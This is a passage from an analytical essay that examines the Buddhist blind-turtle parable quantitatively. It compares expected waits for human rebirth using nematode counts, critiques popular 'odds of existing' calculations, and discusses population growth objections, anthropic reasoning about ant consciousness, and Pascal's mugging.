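That is 67 years × 10²² / 7.4 billion, or 9 × 10¹³ years again. Nematode lifespans vary, but this doesn't change the wait as long as the total number of nematodes stays the same. *C. elegans*, the species biologists usually keep in laboratories, lived 16.7 days on average in *Life cycle and population growth rate of Caenorhabditis elegans*, and earlier studies gave lifespans from about two weeks to nearly three. *Comparison of Life Traits in Two Bacterivorous Nematodes Suggest Different Ecological Strategies* describes other soil species, known as "persisters", that live long and reproduce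 slowly.

The total matters a great deal, and Cael's 10²² is probably too high. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* traces the same figure to a statement by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which cites no source for it. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues made a more careful estimate in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019). They took microscope counts of nematodes from 6,759 soil samples and used 73 global maps of climate, soil, vegetation and other conditions to estimate the numbers in places without samples. Their total was 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, give or take about 15%.

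That count covers only the top 15 centimetres of soil. Nematodes also live deeper down and on the sea floor, and Reducing Suffering reports one estimate of about 10²⁰ tiny animals on the sea floor, mostly nematodes. The same page cites an estimate by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo of 10²¹ nematodes worldwide, rounded to the nearest power of ten. The page's own range is 10²⁰ to 10²², so the human side of Cael's comparison is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, and a match to within a tenth is luck.

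The table shows what the corrected hole and the newer soil count do to the two sides.

| Case | Chance per try | Time between tries | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, Cael's hole | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 years | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ years |
| Turtle, corrected hole | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 years | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ years |
| Nematode, 10²² in the world | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 weeks | 9 × 10¹³ years |
| Nematode, 4.4 × 10²⁰ in the world | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 weeks | 4 × 10¹² years |

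With the newer count, a try at human rebirth is about 80 times as likely to succeed as one of the turtle's tries, and the turtle's wait is about 140,000 times as long as the worm's.

### Beings nobody can count

For the nematode to wait as long as the turtle, the world would need about 6 × 10²⁵ nematodes, thousands of times more than the highest estimate. But the result depends on the reference class, the set of beings counted. Reducing Suffering gives a figure of 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria. If a bacterium could be reborn as a human, and if its dividing in two counted as a death, the same formula would give a wait of about 4.5 × 10²² years, far longer than the turtle's. Cael's decision to leave out single-celled life, made in half a sentence, therefore determines which wait is longer.

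Some modern Buddhists include microscopic creatures in their count. Pure Dhamma's *How the Buddha Described the Chance of Rebirth in the Human Realm* cites the number of these creatures as scientific support for the rarity of human birth. Any census of living beings is seriously limited because, as the article also notes, people can experience only two of the 31 realms the Buddha described, the human and the animal.

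The missing realms include the hells, and the first yoke discourse is about a fool who has fallen into the lower realms, where a single life can be enormously long. If the chance of human birth at each death stays at Cael's 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, the fool's wait equals the turtle's when the average life in the lower realms lasts about 360 years. Rare but very long stays in hell would be enough to raise the average that far. Cael gives the length of a kalpa, an aeon in Indian cosmology, as about 4.32 billion years. If one life in every twelve million lasted a kalpa and the rest lasted three weeks, the average would be about 360 years.

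Biologists cannot tell whether such stays happen, so counting nematodes cannot confirm or refute the Buddha's comparison. The calculation also treats each rebirth as a random draw from all births in the world, whereas the discourse attributes the fool's wait to the absence of good conduct.

### Binazir's life preserver

In June 2011 Binazir wrote an essay about a talk in which the self-help author Mel Robbins put the probability of any particular person existing at one in 400 trillion. It reminded him of a Buddhist image he had heard, in which a turtle comes up through a life preserver "on one try". His version leaves out the yoke, the blindness and the hundred years. It gives the turtle only one try, so it involves the chance of success on a single surfacing rather than an expected wait.

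The Tao of Dating's *Are you a miracle?* gives the full calculation. A life preserver with a hole 80 cm across encloses about half a square metre. Binazir divided that by 341 million km² of ocean and got about one in 700 trillion. This probability is roughly eight times the corrected figure for Cael's yoke, mostly because the hole is bigger. In HuffPost's version of the essay, he jokes that "the scientists and Buddhists seem to agree".

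He then worked out the odds of being born for himself, with these factors:

- The parents meet: 1 in 20,000. Each meets about 10,000 people of the opposite sex out of a possible 200 million.
- They have a child together: 1 in 2,000. He guesses 1 in 10 for each of three steps, from talking to a long-term relationship, and 1 in 2 for its lasting long enough to produce a child.
- The right sperm meets the right egg: 1 in 400 quadrillion, from 4 trillion sperm and 100,000 eggs.
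- Every ancestor survives and has a child: 1 in 10⁴⁵'⁰⁰⁰, from a chance of one half repeated over 150,000 generations.
- The right sperm meets the right egg in each of those generations: 1 in 10²'⁶⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The product is about 1 in 10²'⁶⁸⁵'⁰⁰⁰. To match it, the turtle would have to come up through the life preserver about 181,000 times in a row. Binazir compares these odds to two million people each rolling a trillion-sided die and all getting the same number, but that is far less likely, at about 1 in 10²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The comparison would be accurate with about 224,000 people.

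More than 98% of the zeros come from the last factor, which requires the exact sperm and egg in every generation. The guesses about dating hardly matter, since together they contribute fewer than eight.

As with Mahāsīva's four yokes, each chance has to be calculated given the events before it. Binazir treats his factors as independent, but some aren't. He pairs every sperm a man produces over decades with every egg, although a sperm from one year can't meet an egg from another. He also gives each couple only one chance at the right child. If couples had five children on average, the total would lose about 105,000 zeros, more than twice as many as the survival factor contributes. Survival isn't independent from one generation to the next either, because children inherit health and wealth from their parents and live through some of the same famines.

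Other omissions leave his number with too few zeros. He includes the odds of a couple meeting and having a child only for the reader's own parents. Applying the same 1 in 40 million to all 150,000 generations would add about 1.1 million zeros. He also follows only one ancestor in each generation, though everyone has two parents. Doubling the number of ancestors in each earlier generation would overcorrect, because the same people appear many times in a family tree that deep.

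Binazir's result is so extreme mainly because of the event he chose to calculate, so no reasonable correction would bring it near the turtle's odds. On his figures, the chance that two given people have a child together is 1 in 40 million, about 17 million times the turtle's chance of success. If the child must come from one particular sperm and egg, the chance falls to about 1 in 10²⁵, far below the turtle's. The millions of zeros appear only when every ancestor must also come from a particular sperm and egg.

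The biologist Jerry Coyne anticipates this objection in *What's the probability that you exist?* (2011), a post on Why Evolution Is True. He writes that the same lineage would be much more likely to produce some offspring able to read his post than the specific genetic "you". The yoke discourses describe an even less specific outcome, since the fool only has to be born human again, to any parents and with any body.

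## What the parable can show about chance, evidence and action

In the first yoke discourse, which Sutta Friends' *Chiggala Sutta* also translates, the Buddha attributes the fool's long wait to how beings behave in the lower realms. Cael instead treated rebirth as a lottery in which every dying creature held one ticket.

### Karma and the lottery

If conduct changes the chance of human birth, a single figure for all beings may describe none of them. In an imaginary world, a trillion insects and a million humans die each year. An insect has one chance in a billion of becoming human next. Half the humans have lived well and have one chance in two, and the other half have no chance. Each year, then, 1,000 insects and 250,000 humans are reborn as humans. Averaged over all the deaths, the chance of human birth is about one in four million. But a person who has lived well has one chance in two,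 and an insect's chance is about 250 times smaller than the average.

In *A Precious Human Rebirth*, the Buddhist monk Bhikkhu Pesala makes a rough estimate with the same structure. He guesses that 60,000 living people, or about one in 100,000, have attained nibbāna, the liberation that Buddhists seek, and that they come from about a million people who have meditated in earnest at least once. The rate within that group is 6%. His guesses show how misleading the worldwide figure would be for someone who meditates.

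If rebirth depends on karma and beings in the lower realms do no good, it is hard to see how any of them get out. The Burmese monk Ledi Sayadaw, whose explanation appears in Global Pagoda's *Dhamma and Priceless Human Life* (2010), writes that good deeds are possible there, though very few. He also says that a dying person's old good deeds can produce the thoughts that lead to a good rebirth. If the same is true of a dying animal, a good deed from a much earlier life could eventually bring it back to the human world.

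One reasonable defence of the lottery picture is that nobody can see the causes. In *Re: Chiggala Sutta*, a post to a Pali study list, Amara (2001) argues that a person's past deeds are too many and too unpredictable for us to foretell the next life, so rebirth is "much like a game of chance". Similarly, the order of a shuffled pack of cards is fixed, but the players have to treat the next card as random.

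Amara was replying to Robert Eddison, who pointed out that the Pali commentaries explain *adhicca* with words meaning "without a cause". Amara's account makes that explanation easier to reconcile with karma and with Bodhi's view that the Buddha was speaking rhetorically. Amara also thinks people can improve their odds by developing wisdom.

Some Buddhists think anyone who is already human has good odds of being reborn human. Pure Dhamma (2021) says that a human existence is rare but may include many births in a row. The site uses this distinction between an existence and a birth to explain reports of people being reborn as humans only a few years after they died. The yoke discourses don't make the distinction, but they don't rule it out, because the Buddha never says in them how long a decent person must wait for a human birth.

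### The growing human population

In *Brief notes*, a reader tells a Theravāda teacher that their daughter responded to the turtle parable by asking why, if human birth is so rare, there are so many more humans than there used to be. The teacher replies that even 100 billion people would be few beside the trillions of trillions of other living things, that there are other realms above and below ours, and that the present numbers are temporary. BW Monastery's *If there is rebirth, why is the world's population increasing?* adds that beings from other worlds can be reborn in this one.

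The objection fails if the pool of other beings is large. In the invented world above, humans are dying out, with 251,000 births a year against a million deaths. If each insect's chance of human rebirth rises from one in a billion to one in a million, there will be 1.25 million human births a year and the population will grow, even though 999,999 in a million insects will still not be reborn as humans.

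The daughter has a point, though. If the pool stays the same size while human births increase, the average chance of human birth must have gone up. Population figures in *Can Population Growth Rule Out Reincarnation?* (Bishai, 2000) imply about 175,000 births a year in 50,000 BC and 132 million in 2000, a 750-fold increase. The chance could still be tiny after such an increase. But if good conduct brings about human birth, there should be an explanation for why so many more beings now qualify, and neither reply gives one.

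Bishai, a population researcher at Johns Hopkins, doesn't discuss the turtle. He was answering an older objection, which the philosopher Paul Edwards traced to the early Christian writer Tertullian, that a growing population would run out of souls. In Bishai's model, a fixed number of souls move back and forth between human life and an unseen state. The average stay in the unseen state is

average stay = souls in the unseen state / human births per year.

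Suppose there are 10 billion souls. In 50,000 BC, nearly all of them would have been in the afterlife, where the average stay was about 57,000 years. In 2000, 4 billion would have been there, and the average stay was 30 years. So a fixed number of souls is compatible with population growth if the average stay has become about 1,900 times shorter. Bishai argues that anyone who calls this impossible must claim to know how long souls stay in the afterlife. Edwards had assumed that they return instantly.

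Bishai uses the model to defend rebirth, but it doesn't make human birth rare. Even with 100 billion souls, the average wait in 2000 is only about 700 years, in which the turtle would surface seven times. The wait would match the turtle's only if about 7 × 10²⁵ beings were waiting, using the corrected size for Cael's hole. A defender of the parable therefore has to include the vast pool of other creatures and worlds that Bishai left out.

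In a 2011 Guardian article that survives on Colombo Telegraph as *Can population growth be reconciled with Buddhist reincarnation?*, Ed Halliwell objects to counting souls because Buddhists deny that a permanent self passes from one life to the next. He suggests that human consciousness might appear as more people at one time than at another, as the sea has different numbers of waves in different weather.

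Given these replies, no census could count against the parable, because any rise in human numbers can be explained by beings arriving from elsewhere and any fall by beings leaving. The teacher in *Brief notes* predicts a massive fall. Bishai accepts that population data can't settle the matter. He considers interviewing children who say they remember past lives to find out how long they spent between lives, but notes that such children aren't a representative sample of the dead. The objection therefore doesn't refute the parable, and Buddhists still accept the rarity of human birth on other grounds.

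By far the weakest of the teacher's replies is that many people are human only on the outside, while inwardly they live like animals or hungry ghosts. This would let him leave as many people out of the human count as he needed. It also fits badly with Majjhima Nikāya 129, where the fool who is reborn poor, sickly and badly behaved still counts as human.

Halliwell thinks the whole calculation misses the purpose of Buddhism. He recalls the Buddha's story of a man shot with a poisoned arrow, who would die if he refused to have it removed until he knew who had shot him. The story is a good reason not to spend one's life on the question. But it is still relevant to ask whether the turtle would succeed sooner than the fool, because the Buddha himself says so.

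### When a rare outcome is evidence

Everyone who hears the parable is already human, and it is tempting to treat this as a remarkable fact that needs explaining. Whether a rare outcome is evidence depends on how likely it would be under competing explanations. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and an outcome E, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)].

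An event's rarity is not by itself evidence against chance. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet most orders give no reason to suspect the dealer. A pack sorted by suit and number does give a reason, because a cheat is much more likely than an honest shuffle to produce it.

In the HuffPost version of his essay, Binazir defines a miracle as an event so unlikely that it is almost impossible, and concludes that you are one. By that definition, the result of every shuffle of a deck of cards is also a miracle, because any particular order is extremely unlikely. Coyne replies on Why Evolution Is True that the real probability that you exist is 1. He is right if we take it as given that you are here to ask, but Binazir was trying to calculate the probability before any of your ancestors had met. Neither probability is evidence that anything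 arranged your birth.

The turtle's case also involves a selection effect. Suppose one hypothesis is that half of all rebirths are human, and another is that one in a trillion is. Under either hypothesis, the people who hear the parable will be human. The last fraction in the formula is therefore 1, and the fact that a listener is human doesn't favour either hypothesis. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't learn from the interviews how many tickets lost.

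### Ants and Jovians

Some philosophers and scientists try to draw conclusions from the fact that they are human. They ask us to reason as if each of us were a random pick from a reference class of observers. The arguments below use the parable's comparison between a few humans and a great many small animals, though none of them is about the turtle.

Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, takes the reference class to be all conscious animals on Earth. There are far more ants than humans, so if ants were conscious, we should expect to be ants. He recognises that a crude version of this argument would lead him to the absurd conclusion that Chinese people aren't conscious, since he lives in Australia, which has about a fiftieth of China's population. He answers that about 80% of people aren't Chinese, so it isn't surprising that he isn't either. The result therefore depends on how one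 divides the class, in this case whether one compares Chinese people with Australians or with everyone else.

To avoid arbitrary divisions, Standish uses body mass. He combines a biological law relating a species' population density to its size with data on how many species there are of each size. The number of animals of mass m then falls in proportion to m^(−3/2), and the share heavier than M is

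(M / m₀)^(−1/2),

where m₀ is the mass of the smallest conscious animal. If that is a roundworm of about a microgram, only one conscious animal in 100,000 weighs more than 10 kg. If it is an ant, about one in 10,000 does. Since humans weigh more than 10 kg, Standish rejects the consciousness of all animals down to roundworms with 99.7% confidence, and down to ants with 99%. For mammals he gets only about 90%, which he considers too weak to rule anything out.

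He reaches these percentages by mistakenly setting the prior probability that all the animals are conscious at 1, which no evidence can lower. This is easily fixed by giving equal priors to his roundworm hypothesis and to a rival on which a tenth of conscious animals weigh more than 10 kg. Our size then favours the rival by 10,000 to 1. The more serious problem is the assumption that we are a random sample.

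In *An argument that insects are not conscious*, Pruss (2017) sets out the insect version and doubts that it is a good argument. One could restrict the class to intelligent observers, but he thinks this looks ad hoc and asks why we shouldn't then restrict it to observers of exactly our intelligence. Pruss (2012) was inclined to see a similar argument about mammals as a joke, or as a challenge to work out how such reasoning works.

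Heath White, commenting on Pruss's 2017 post, points out that "embodied" can replace "conscious" in the argument. It would then follow that insects probably have no bodies, because if they did, we should be surprised not to be insects. But we can see that insects have bodies, so something is wrong with the method. White thinks it leaves out most of what we know. Given everything else we know about ourselves, it isn't surprising that we aren't insects.

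Another commenter objects that a person couldn't have been born to different parents, let alone as an ant. Pruss has some sympathy with this objection, but worries that it would also rule out good arguments. For example, someone can use DNA to estimate the probability that Darth Vader is his father, even though he couldn't have had a different father.

Physicists have had the same dispute about observers elsewhere in the universe. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) imagine a theory that predicts many more intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere than on Earth. They argue that it would be absurd to reject the theory without looking at Jupiter, merely because it makes humans untypical. With H humans and J Jovians, someone who assumes we were drawn at random from all these beings multiplies the theory's probability by H/(H + J). That would be right if somebody had drawn one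 being at random, but nobody has, and Hartle and Srednicki call this mistake the "selection fallacy". They add that both of them are human, yet it would plainly be wrong to square the factor as if there had been two independent draws.

Don Page replied in *Typicality Defended* (2007) that we may be untypical but probably aren't, and that we should count it against a theory if it makes our observations rare among all observations. Sean Carroll takes a middle position in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). He would treat us as a random choice only among observers who share our data. Since we know that we aren't Jovians, it doesn't matter how many of them there are. The same is true of ants. This restriction isn't ad hoc in the way Pruss feared, because it comes from using all the evidence we have. Standish himself accepted, in a comment on Dave Bacon's blog, that anyone convinced that ants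 are conscious could conclude that this kind of reasoning is at fault.

Hartle and Srednicki say there is no process that puts a being into one kind of body rather than another. Buddhists who believe in rebirth think there is one, karma, but it is far from an even draw. Standish's conclusion would also be a problem for the Buddhist teachers who count insects to show how rare human birth is. If insects aren't conscious, they aren't among the beings waiting to become human, and human birth is much less rare than the teachers think. Counting can't settle the disagreement, because Standish and the teachers disagree about which creatures to count.

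### A chance already in hand

The parable can look like an appeal to act on a remote possibility. Philosophers call the extreme form of such an appeal Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky (2007) introduced in *Pascal's Mugging*. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with something much better. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he chooses by expected value, multiplying each payoff by its probability. If he thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep the promise, the mugger only has to offer more than a quadrillion times the wallet's value to persuade him.

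Yudkowsky's version shows why lowering the probability may not help. In a notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and adding one more arrow gives a tower of powers with that many threes. A promised payoff can therefore grow much faster than the length of its description, and perhaps faster than its probability shrinks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that this kind of recklessness is a problem well beyond expected-value theory, because reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any certain finite payoff.

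The monks are in a different position from Pascal because the improbable event has already happened, so the Buddha isn't asking them to bet on it. In Dhamma.gift's text of the second yoke discourse, he tells them, "You have obtained that human state", and then uses "therefore" to introduce his call for exertion.

Still, the "therefore" needs more than rarity to support it. Being struck by lightning is rare, and nobody treasures it. The turtle itself gains nothing by putting its neck through the yoke, at least until Nichiren gives it a sandalwood log to cool its belly. What matters is what a person can do with a human life and whether the opportunity will come again. If V is the value of what this life makes possible, and r is the chance of getting an equally good opportunity later, then roughly

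loss from wasting this life = V × (1 − r).

The odds of having been born human don't appear in the formula. A person loses nothing by waiting if they are certain to get another chance, and everything if they will never get one, whether their birth as a human was certain or a trillion-to-one chance.

Buddhist teachers base their estimates of both V and r on doctrine. V is large because humans can understand the four truths and become free of rebirth. In the first yoke discourse, r is very small for the fool. Pesala gives a reason to think it is small for better people too, because the opportunity includes a teaching that people can still hear, and he estimates, while calling it speculation, that the next Buddha is at least 100,000 years away. If Pure Dhamma is right that human births come in long runs, r is higher for someone who is human now, and there is less hurry. Because of karma, r also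 depends on what the person does, so waiting is least risky for people who are already living well.

The parable leaves open how much a person should give up for this opportunity. Pesala writes approvingly of Sister Hla Myint, a nurse in Rangoon with a malignant growth in her throat, who chose meditation instead of surgery or radiation. She reasoned that treatment might fail and would have side effects, whereas meditation would at least bring her closer to nibbāna. But the value of a human life is also a reason for treatment, which might have given her more years to meditate.

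For someone who already accepts the Buddha's teaching, the parable is not a Pascal's mugging. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the term requires a very small probability as well as very high stakes, but Pesala guesses that 6% of earnest meditators succeed. An outsider would be much closer to Pascal's position if he gave rebirth one chance in a billion and a teacher urged him to become a monk anyway because liberation is worth so much. The Buddha was speaking to monks, who had already accepted the doctrine that makes the parable urgent.
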